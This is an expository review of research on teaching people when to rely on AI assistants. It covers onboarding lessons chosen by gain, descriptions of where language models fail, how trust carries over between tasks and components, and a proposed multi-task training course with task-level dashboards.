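With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss E is the chance of being wrong. If the AI errs on 20% of questions about musicians and the user errs on 30%, the user should still rely on the AI for those questions.

Checking every possible set of lessons would take far too long, so the algorithm is greedy, which means that it adds whichever lesson helps most at each step:

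1. Start with no lessons and calculate the user's total loss from habit alone.
2. For every available case, and every possible radius around it, calculate what the total loss would be if the user learned that lesson.
3. Keep the case and radius that reduce the loss most.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are as many lessons as the course has time for.

A lesson with a large radius applies to more cases, but it may be wrong for some of them. A consistency condition limits this by requiring that at least a share α of the cases inside the radius have the same correct action as the practice case. If α is 0.8, a lesson that covers 50 cases must give the right action for at least 40 of them. If α is 1, it must do so for all 50, and if α is 0, there is no limit.

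If α is 1 and people learn exactly as the model assumes, the greedy choice achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement that the best set of the same size would. Suppose habit alone leads to 20 errors in 100 cases and the best set of nine lessons would cut this to 10. The greedy set would then leave at most about 13.7 errors. The guarantee applies to simulated learners, and real ones may forget a lesson or apply it too widely.

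### What the trainer needs to know

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much the method depends on good information about the user. In one simulation, users were usually more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. The table shows how far their accuracy fell short of the best achievable after 30 lessons.

| What the algorithm had to work with | Shortfall in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
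| Full information | 6.4 |
| No knowledge of the user's habit | 6.9 |
| No knowledge of how often the user is right | 13.5 |
| Neither, and users misjudge the radius | 15.1 |
| No lessons at all | 16.7 |

In this simulation, choosing lessons without knowing the user's accuracy removed most of the benefit, while not knowing their habit made little difference. Errors of up to 25 percentage points in the user's estimated error rates did no noticeable harm, so a rough estimate was enough. An employer who wants to choose lessons this way should therefore test staff on a sample of cases without the AI, as well as testing the AI.

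Random selection also did fairly well in simulation, despite its problem with rare errors. In another test, a simulated user recognised six of ten kinds of picture perfectly and guessed at the rest, with help from an image classifier that was right about 90% of the time. Habit alone, without any lessons, gave 91.0% accuracy. Eight randomly chosen lessons raised this to 95.3%, and eight chosen by the greedy algorithm raised it to 96.4%.

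In that simulation, the user mainly had to learn which pictures it was bad at, and these made up a large part of any random sample. It also drew the right lesson from every example. Random selection is a much worse choice when the weakness is rare or when people have to work out the lesson for themselves.

### Contrasting examples

A single practice case doesn't show users how far to generalize from it. Suppose an AI answers questions about musicians well and questions about film actors badly. Someone who sees it correctly answer a question about a singer might conclude that it is good at questions about singers, celebrities or people in general.

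Mozannar and colleagues deal with this by showing two more cases from near the edge of the region, one just inside, where the lesson still holds, and one just outside, where the opposite action is correct. In this example, the trainer could show a question about a singer who once appeared in a film and a question about an actor who once made a record. Comparing them should help the trainee see which difference matters.

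In each lesson, the trainee first answers the question, then learns the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether to rely on the AI in such cases. The trainee then sees the two contrasting examples and a list of ten words typical of the region, and finally writes a rule describing the region and what to do there.

### Half the trainees found the pattern

To test this, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 online workers in the US to answer questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. They had found that one of the best real models for the task did badly on only a few small groups of questions, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

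One group of 50 had nine lessons chosen by the greedy algorithm. A second group saw no contrasting examples, and its lessons were chosen by LIME, an older method that highlights the words that most influenced the AI. Both groups then answered 15 questions and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer. A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

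| Group | Overall score | Score when using the AI | Score when answering alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Greedy lessons, all 50 people | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Greedy lessons, 25 who found the pattern | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Greedy lessons, 25 who did not | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| LIME lessons, all 50 people | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |

Overall, people with greedy lessons did about as well as people without lessons. This is mildly encouraging, because only the people without lessons could see the AI's answers. But users at work can normally see the AI's output, so this experiment can't show whether the lessons would help them.

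Half of the people with greedy lessons wrote rules that correctly named the topics the AI was good or bad at. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, or unrelated to its errors. Only those who found the pattern scored higher than the group without lessons. With LIME lessons, 14 of 50 people found it. The greedy lessons were clearly better at helping people find the pattern, though the contrasting examples may have helped more than the choice of cases.

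The gain among those who found the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were not randomly assigned to understand the lessons. Those who understood them may have been more careful or better at the task. Their advantage over the other 25 came mainly from the questions they answered themselves.

If they had applied what they knew about the AI, they should also have scored very well when they used it, because it was always right on its good topics. They scored only 53.4%. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed over questions at random would have scored about 47% on those questions. Mozannar and colleagues also note that people often didn't follow the rules they had written.

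The algorithm could also have chosen better lessons. It had no information about these workers' habits or accuracy, and in the simulations, lessons chosen without that information had achieved little.

### Choosing by gain

Half of the trainees had failed to describe the regions themselves, so the next method supplied the descriptions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, which finds regions where users' habits should change and describes each one in words. For each practice case, it needs data on whether the AI is right, whether people are right on their own, and whether they currently use the AI's answer.

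The value of a lesson about a region N is its gain, the loss under current habits minus the loss under the new rule:

G(N) = Σ (loss from current habit − loss from new rule), summed over the cases in N

Suppose a region has 100 cases, the AI is right on 90% of them, people alone are right on 70%, and they currently rely on the AI 40% of the time. If their reliance doesn't depend on whether a particular answer is right, they get 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78 cases right. If they followed the lesson "always use the AI here", they would get 90 right, a gain of 12.

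The next table adds three invented regions, also with 100 cases each.

| Region | AI right | User right | Current reliance | Right answers now | Best rule | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 70% | 40% | 78 | Always use the AI | 12 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 80% | 73 | Never use the AI | 12 |
| C | 50% | 80% | 10% | 77 | Never use the AI | 3 |
| D | 60% | 50% | 80% | 58 | Always use the AI | 2 |

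Failures in region B are rarer than those in regions C and D but more useful to show, because people still accept most of the AI's answers there. People already avoid the AI in region C, and in region D they have nothing better to replace it with. A trainer who looked only for the AI's worst failures would still start with C and D. In region A, the most useful lesson is about the AI's successes. Choosing material by gain can therefore correct both under-reliance and overreliance, which a course made up only of failures can't do.

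### Finding regions and describing them

IntegrAI first uses an existing model to turn each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for the region, defined by a centre and a size, and the action that together produce the largest gain. Each region must be big enough to matter, small enough to describe, and consistent in which action is correct. In one test, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same action had to be right for at least 80% of them. After finding a region, the algorithm assumes that users have learned that lesson and looks for the next one.

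A language model then writes a description from 15 cases inside the region and five outside. The first attempt is often too broad, so the algorithm finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises the description to account for both.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because the captions recorded only what was present. After the algorithm added counterexamples, including a busy city street, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway. In another test, the description of a set of apple pictures was "fruit" when written without cases from outside the set and "apple" when written with them.

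Each region becomes a lesson with three steps:

1. The trainee does a case from the region and can choose to use the AI's answer.
2. The trainee learns whether they and the AI were right.
3. The trainee sees the description of the region, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and a gallery of other cases from it.

At the end, trainees repeat the lessons whose practice case they got wrong.

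### Road images and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks with people recruited online. In the first, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Faster R-CNN, an object detector published in 2015, drew a box around any light it found and gave a confidence score. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions on 14 subjects. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, provided an answer and a one-sentence explanation for each question. Everyone who worked with the AI, with or without lessons, first saw a card describing its accuracy.

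During the test, when a case fell within one of the regions, some groups also saw the region's description and advice to use or ignore the AI. On the road images, a comparison group practised with feedback on cases chosen by DOMINO, an older method that looks only for the AI's errors. This group saw no region descriptions.

| Condition | Accuracy on road images | Accuracy on exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
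| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| IntegrAI lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| DOMINO practice cases | 80.4% | not tested |

On the road images, people with IntegrAI lessons scored 5.4 points higher than people with the AI and no lessons, or about one more correct image in 20. This was the only reliable difference from the group without lessons, and it only just passed the usual significance threshold after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.042). People with lessons also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Each group had roughly 50 people.

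It is much less clear that IntegrAI's choice of cases produced the improvement. Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice alone can't explain it, because the DOMINO group did not improve significantly. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups practised on blurred images and learned the right answers, which may explain much of the gain.

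The descriptions were often too vague to use. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most of the dataset. Seven of the ten descriptions mentioned traffic lights, which people were trying to detect. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred image contains a traffic light can't use such a description to decide whether to trust the AI.

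IntegrAI did poorly in a separate test, in which Mozannar and colleagues planted regions of good and bad performance in the data and tried to recover them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its regions matched the planted ones at 0.02 for the road images and 0.17 for the exam questions.

The exam lessons, which described regions such as questions about marketing, sociology or psychology, were easier to understand but made no difference to accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already signalled uncertainty, for example with statements that the question could not be answered from the information given. They also point to the wide gap between the AI and people. Learning that the AI is weak on a subject doesn't help someone who knows even less about it.

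### Recommendations without lessons

Recommendations would take much less effort than a course, since users could just follow them. But on the exam questions, people who received only recommendations scored 69.8%, about five points lower than people who received neither lessons nor recommendations, and took six seconds longer per question. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Mozannar suggests that recommendations without training confuse people and that people dislike being told what to do.

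This explanation may be right, but the evidence for the five-point drop is weaker than the article implies. After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. On the road images, people who saw only recommendations scored about four points higher than people who saw neither, though this could also be chance. The two experiments don't establish that recommendations generally do harm.

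Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help in either task. On the road images, people given both pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% for people given lessons alone, and their accuracy was close to the AI's. They may have stopped using their own judgement on cases where it would have helped. But we can't be sure, because Mozannar and colleagues report only final accuracy and use of the button, not how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

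### Do language models fail in patterns?

All of this assumes that an AI's errors fall into regions that a person can recognise. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, checked this for language models in order to find out why the exam lessons had failed. They propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

- coverage = the AI's errors within the group ÷ all of its errors
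- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on 1,000 questions, and 30 of them fall within a group of 60 questions about fractions. The group has a coverage of 30%, because it contains 30 of the 100 errors, and an error ratio of 1, because the AI got 30 of its questions wrong and 30 right. A broader group such as "hard questions" might have higher coverage, but the AI would also get many of those questions right, so a warning about them would be less useful.

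Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if the AI got at least a third of them wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each one required. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. On the maths and health exam questions they examined, GPT-3.5 was also clearly weak in some subjects. The failure patterns differed between models, so a course written for one model could mislead people who use the next.

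Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these known patterns. Another language model scored each method's descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. IntegrAI averaged about 2.9 across seven combinations of model and dataset. Simply giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common averaged about 3.6. Stringham and colleagues doubt that a description scoring 3 is useful for teaching, because it often leaves out something important. A method also loses no points for adding patterns that aren't real.

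### Knowing when the AI fails but having no better answer

Stringham and colleagues also argue that final accuracy was the wrong way to judge the exam lessons. They showed 20 people exam questions from the earlier study and asked whether they would use the AI for each one. They then learned the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses that Mozannar and colleagues had used, and went through the questions again. This time, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the AI would fail.

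The study had no control group. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and they saw the same questions twice. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions. People may have inferred that the AI could handle anything the descriptions didn't warn about. Or they may have become more willing to say they would use it, which would be a change in bias rather than sensitivity.

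The results by subject show that a description can mislead. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. Contrasting examples are meant to prevent this by showing people where a description stops applying.

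The improvement could be real even though final accuracy did not rise. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right two-thirds of the time, while people in the exam study answered only 53% of questions correctly alone. Most of them would do better to accept the AI's answer even in a subject where they correctly expect it to be weak. Coverage and error ratio identify where the AI fails, but they leave out the user's own accuracy, which the gain formula includes. Knowing where the AI fails could still be useful at work if users can look up the answer or ask a colleague, which people in the exam study could not do.

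### Automatic searches for failures

Newer methods go beyond sorting existing errors and write new questions to find more. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, alternate between a broad search for questions on topics not yet tried and a narrow search that makes small changes to an earlier question, such as swapping a name. To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each one a score:

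score = share of its variants that failed + β √(log N ÷ n)

Here n is how often the program has already built on that question, N is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much weight unexplored questions get. The search therefore concentrates on questions whose variants the model often gets wrong, but also returns to ones it has hardly tried. It uses only questions whose answers the program can check, for instance by running code or searching the web, because an ambiguous question could otherwise be mistaken for a model failure.

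The program then groups failures by both topic and kind of mistake. To describe a group, it gives a language model a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group. It pairs each failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs serve the same purpose as the contrasting examples in the 2021 lessons, and a trainer could show them to users directly.

The error rates from such a search don't measure ordinary performance, because the search is designed to find failures. When Huang and colleagues started from exam questions in MMLU, which the IntegrAI study also drew on, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the questions in the search and GPT-4o mini failed 65%. A trainer who used these results would have to correct any false impression they gave of the models' usual error rates.

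A pattern in the errors may also be a coincidence. If a model often fails on long questions about tax, the length may have nothing to do with it. *TRUE* (2026) describes a test that adds the suspected cause to problems the model had solved and removes it from problems the model had failed. If the answers change as expected, the trainer has better reason to teach that cause as a warning sign.

These searches examine only the model. To choose which failures to teach, a trainer would still have to measure how often staff get similar cases right on their own and how often they accept the AI's answer. Mozannar and colleagues collected this information from 25 people on 400 of the road images and used statistical models to estimate it for the rest.

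## Does a lesson about one task carry over to another?

A training course can cover only a few of the tasks that people will give a general-purpose assistant. The same chatbot may summarise reports, add up figures and answer questions about employment law, and it may do one of these well and another badly. People have to guess how far a lesson about one task applies to another, and they may extend their distrust to tasks the chatbot does well or their confidence to tasks it does badly.

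In the earlier two-task example, the user scored 82.5% by following the AI only on the task it did better. Either mistake would lower that score to 75%.

### Judging unfamiliar answers by familiar ones

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested what people do when they can check an AI on some items but not on others. Half of their 300 participants classified shapes and half classified animals. Some items were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. The others were invented shapes, with names like "Scleratice", or obscure animals such as the markhor. A simulated AI named each item, and participants, who were never told the correct answers, said whether they thought it was right.

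Each participant worked through three phases of ten items. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. On familiar items, participants judged the AI's answer correctly 99.7% of the time for shapes and 90.4% for animals. On unfamiliar items, they were correct about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

They were nevertheless more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar item if it had just named a familiar one correctly. Pareek and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals, but these seem to be miscalculated. Their regression coefficients, 0.472 and 0.576 in size, give odds ratios of e^0.472 = 1.60 and e^0.576 = 1.78. With these ratios, if half of people accepted the AI's answer after it got a familiar item wrong, about 62% would accept it after it got one right for shapes, and 64% for animals.

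Pareek and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust. It changed how often people accepted the AI's answers, but they still judged only half of the unfamiliar items correctly. The AI was right 60% of the time over the whole session, so someone who accepted every answer would probably have done better.

The shortcut can work only if the system is about as accurate on things people don't know as on things they do. Otherwise, as Pareek and colleagues warn, it can lead to unwarranted trust or distrust. An accountant who tests an assistant on tax questions learns little about its accuracy on employment law. And if a system does better on common topics than on obscure ones, people who test it on what they know will tend to overestimate its accuracy on other topics.

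### How trust recovered

Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each phase. When the AI's accuracy dropped, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before the third phase, four-fifths of participants read a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The rest read no message. The AI then performed identically for everyone.

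Without a message, trust recovered only partly, even though accuracy had returned to its original level. The table shows how each message changed final trust compared with no message, calculated from the differences Pareek and colleagues report.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

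Only the update message did reliably better than no message. It raised trust above its first-phase level, even though there had been no update and the AI was only as accurate as it had been in that phase. A real update announcement could also create unwarranted trust at work if staff took it to mean they could forget every earlier warning, including those about tasks the update had not improved.

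Pareek and colleagues don't report whether the messages changed which answers people accepted.

### One faulty part in a larger system

In experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. Trust fell after any sign of incompetence, even one that didn't affect the plant's performance. People tended to use automation when they trusted it and switch to manual control when they distrusted it, so distrust that spreads is likely to affect reliance too.

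FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, a 2021 study that it records as failed. According to its abstract, that study's results differed from the original on which beliefs best predict trust and how often people chose automatic control. These differences don't contradict the finding about how distrust spreads, but they are a reason for caution about the original results.

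In experiments with aircraft gauges, distrust spread more widely. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while flying a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one overall impression of both aids, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust. With component-specific trust, people would judge each aid by its own record.

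With only two gauges, one unreliable aid made up half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments with four and eight gauges, in which one unreliable aid still lowered trust in the others. False alarms had a stronger effect than missed faults.

Suppose seven of eight aids are perfect and one is right 70% of the time. Their average reliability is about 96%. A user who treats every aid as 96% reliable trusts the faulty one far too much and the other seven slightly too little.

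Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks and in unrelated devices such as the autopilot and the landing gear. The result was similar when 120 people imagined a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light. But the main statistical test averaged the failed device with the other four, so it doesn't show how much distrust spread. Some spread was also reasonable, because participants knew nothing else about these devices and one fault may be a sign of poor maintenance.

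### Separate voices for separate jobs

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, found a way to keep distrust from spreading. They asked 82 students to adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. The automatic control worked perfectly in every room at first, but then its reliability in one room fell to 60%.

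For some students, a single assistant controlled the whole house, and a fault in one room lowered their trust in the controls for every room. For the others, each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, and trust fell only for the faulty room. But in both groups, students reduced their use of the automatic control only in the room where it was failing.

Students could easily see whether a light had reached the right level, and the simulator told them the result for each room. In the research that Lopez and colleagues review, weaker cues did not stop errors in one component from affecting trust in others. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but one drone's errors still affected people's trust in the rest. Walliser and colleagues gave separate feedback on each component, which helped people tell them apart, but one unreliable component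 still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

### Which tasks seem alike

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how trust in a machine carries over from one task to another. They showed 32 people either a household robot, which picked up objects and moved around a room, or a simulated self-driving car, which parked and handled junctions. Each person watched the machine attempt two tasks of the same kind and either succeed at both or fail at both. Before and after watching, they rated their trust in the machine on three other tasks.

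Trust carried over mostly between similar tasks. After people watched the household robot, their ratings for the task they had watched and a new task of the same kind differed by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. For a task of the other kind, the gap was 1.78 points. Soh and colleagues also conclude that trust carried over a little between different kinds of task, but the evidence for this is weak because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Inconsistent ratings alone would also have produced an average change above zero.

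How far trust carried over also depended on the difficulty of the tasks. After people had watched the car succeed at one task, their trust in its ability to do an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in the task they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. People assumed that a car that could do a hard task could also do an easy one, but not the reverse. Failure on an easy task seemed to cast doubt on harder ones, the opposite direction from success, but this result was not statistically reliable.

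These assumptions work well for human skills, but they can fail for language models. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised their estimate.

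When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most pairs left people's estimates unchanged. The researchers therefore focused on pairs likely to matter and trained a statistical model to predict people's reactions. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. Because these pairs were not chosen at random, the difference between the figures is more informative than the figures themselves. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour had little effect on expectations about a chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

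Some of the mistakes people made would be very hard to avoid. Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. It also got a question on household saving right but failed at basic arithmetic. People who saw the correct answers became more confident that it would get the other questions right.

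Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, because people become too confident in them. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, and lowest for a user who would rely on a model only when 99% sure of it. But at that threshold the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and making fewer errors doesn't raise it. On the questions each model got wrong, people's predicted confidence averaged roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much smaller model. GPT-4's low score therefore doesn't show that people relying on it would end up with more wrong answers.

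### Expectations that last into the next task

Vafa and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people as they used one simulated AI for three jobs in varying order. The AI was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Each job had ten cases, and people learned the correct answer after each one.

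People who ended one task with ten points more confidence in the AI started the next with three or four points more. So someone who finished the grammar checks thinking the AI was right 40% of the time would expect its accuracy on travel plans to be 12 to 16 points lower than someone who thought it was right 80% of the time. Some carry-over makes sense if systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others, though Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational standard.

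The larger problem is that people corrected their expectations only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, would require. Suppose users expect 80% accuracy, give that expectation the weight of ten observed cases, and then see the AI get three out of ten right. By Bayes' rule, they should now expect (8 + 3) ÷ 20 = 55% accuracy. If they adjust half as much, they still expect 67.5%, more than twice the 30% they observed. People decided whether to hand a case to the AI mainly based on these expectations, so a high expectation left over from one task can lead to overreliance on the next.

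People distinguish between tasks by what could go wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used one AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it less to draft emails (an average rating of 3.10) than to do three advisory or low-stakes tasks (3.85 to 3.95), and they strongly preferred to approve the emails themselves. These ratings seem to reflect discomfort with an action that can't be undone, although the paper describes them as trust calibrated to each task. The students would have been warier of the emails even if the agent had written excellent emails and given poor advice.

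### When trust stays specific and when it spreads

Trust seems to stay specific to one task when people see the parts of a system as separate agents, or when they can judge each part's performance for themselves. The operators of the simulated spacecraft, for instance, became warier of missed alarms but not of diagnoses. Trust tends to spread when tasks look alike, when one agent appears to do everything, and when people cannot independently judge how well the system does the new task.

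A chatbot usually has the same name, text box and writing style for every job, and users often can't tell whether its answers are right. Most of the evidence that distrust spreads comes from studies of gauges, robots and imagined journeys, so applying it to chatbots is partly an inference. But Biswas and colleagues found carry-over between tasks with a multipurpose assistant, which supports that inference.

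Sometimes a loss of trust in one task should carry over to others. If an assistant misreads scanned documents, its summaries, calculations and answers will all be unreliable when they come from a scan. A trainer who presents this as a weakness in summarising has misidentified the problem. Staff need to learn the cause so that they are cautious about scans in every task but stay confident about typed documents.

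### A course for four kinds of task

These results suggest that a course should cover several tasks and show where the system's performance changes within each. No published trial seems to have tested such a course as a whole, though experiments support some of its parts.

Suppose an office uses one assistant for four jobs. For each job, staff see one clear success, one clear failure, and two nearly identical cases, one that the assistant gets right and one that it gets wrong. That makes 16 practice cases, which would take 48 minutes at three minutes each. The examples below are invented. A real trainer would have to test the assistant to find out where it starts to make errors.

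| Job | Success | Failure | Near-identical pair: right, then wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | Keeps every main finding | Omits an important exception | Exception in the main text; same exception in a footnote |
| Adding up tables | Totals a long column | Counts some costs twice | Table without subtotals; same table with subtotals |
| Answering policy questions | Explains a complicated rule | Cites a rule no longer in force | Rule unchanged for years; similar rule changed last month |
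| Drafting replies to customers | Handles an angry complaint well | Offers a refund that the firm doesn't allow | Complaint inside the refund period; same complaint a week late |

Biswas and colleagues found that people may carry expectations from one job into the next, but Vafa and colleagues found that a single answer often doesn't change people's view of an unrelated question. A trainer therefore can't assume that a lesson about summaries will affect only how people judge summaries, or that it will carry over to calculations. Teaching each of the four jobs directly avoids relying on people to guess how a lesson about one applies to another.

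Trainers should show a success as well as a failure for each task, so that a warning about footnotes doesn't lead people to write summaries by hand. The successes should include hard cases, since people in the robot study carried trust from hard tasks to easier ones. If the assistant fails at something that looks easy, the trainer should say so and show a harder case that it handles well, or people may conclude that it can't do the harder work either.

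The near-identical pairs are meant to show where a lesson stops applying, like the contrasting examples in the research on choosing practice cases. They work only if staff can see which difference between the two cases matters. The two football questions would make a poor pair because nothing obvious explains why Llama-2 answered only one correctly. When a trainer can't find a visible difference, the lesson should be to check every answer of that kind.

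Mixing tasks during training, instead of teaching them in blocks, should keep the AI's results on one task from setting people's expectations for a whole block of another. The evidence is indirect, and mixing has its own risk. In the study by Pareek and colleagues, an AI mistake on one item made people less likely to accept its next answer, even though the next item was of a different kind. The trainer should therefore label each case with its task and keep a separate running score for each task. None of these experiments compared mixed and blocked practice, but a trial could.

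Staff should write down their own answer or judgement before they learn the correct one. After each case, they would find out whether they and the assistant were right, and which feature of the case mattered. Feedback on single cases may not be enough, because participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs too slowly even when they were told every answer. At the end of the course, staff should therefore also see the assistant's measured accuracy on each job. They also need these figures because the assistant is wrong in half of the practice cases, and its real error rate will usually be much lower.

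An employer could also give each job its own button or named tool, as Lopez and colleagues gave each room its own voice. That experiment involved lights and a fault that students could easily see, so it is weak evidence about office work. Separate names could also mislead people about weaknesses that all the tools share, such as misreading scans.

### Testing whether the lesson travels

The final test should use new cases, because people who see the practice cases again may remember the answers. It should also include a job that the course didn't cover, such as translating a letter. For each of the five jobs, staff could review four right answers and four wrong ones, and choose whether to accept, reject or spend time checking each one. A comparison group would take an equally long course showing only successes in the same four jobs.

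On the four taught jobs, a good course should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Translation, which the course doesn't cover, would test whether the lesson carries over. If people who had seen failures rejected more correct translations than the comparison group, distrust would have spread to the untaught task. If both groups accepted wrong translations equally often, the caution would not have carried over. Ideally, people who had seen failures would check translations more, because the course would not have taught them how well the assistant translates.

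A trial would need about 95 decisions on wrong translations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40% in the share of wrong translations that people accept. If each person made four of these decisions, each group would need at least 24 people, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

Whenever the supplier changed the model, the trainer could run the 16 practice cases and a fresh sample through the new version, then tell staff which weaknesses remained.

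## Do dashboards that break performance down by task type help?

A course that concentrates on failures can't show staff how rare those failures are, and staff will forget some of what they practised. A task-level dashboard would let them check the system's measured performance on each type of task while they work. An overall accuracy figure helps people decide whether to use a system at all, but a breakdown can also help them decide when to use it, as long as they can tell which type of task they have.

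Mozannar and colleagues gave everyone in their road-image study a small version of such a dashboard, which they call a human-AI card. It resembles a model card, a short document developers write to describe a model and its performance. Their card listed overall accuracy on the images (78% for the AI and 72% for people), then the AI's accuracy on six kinds of image.

| Kind of image | AI accuracy |
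| --- | --- |
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |

The AI's accuracy differed by 28 points between the top and bottom rows, which the overall figure doesn't show. But participants were trying to find out whether the image contained a traffic light, so they couldn't tell which of those rows applied until they knew the answer. They were more likely to recognise daylight or an empty road, but the AI's accuracy in those conditions was within five points of its average.

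Sorting the same results by the AI's answer, which users can see, would have been more useful. Suppose that of 100 images, 50 have no traffic light, 35 have one to four, and 15 have more than five. These shares are invented, but they reproduce the overall accuracy of 78%. The AI would then report a light in 42 images and be right about 83% of the time. It would report no light in the other 58 and be right about 74% of the time. With these two figures on a card, users would know to look harder when the AI finds nothing.

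Because everyone received the card, the study can't show what the card contributed. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that it may explain why people with the AI did at least as well as people alone or the AI alone. That was true on the exam questions, but on the road images, people who had the card and the AI but no lessons scored slightly below both.

### What people do with an overall figure

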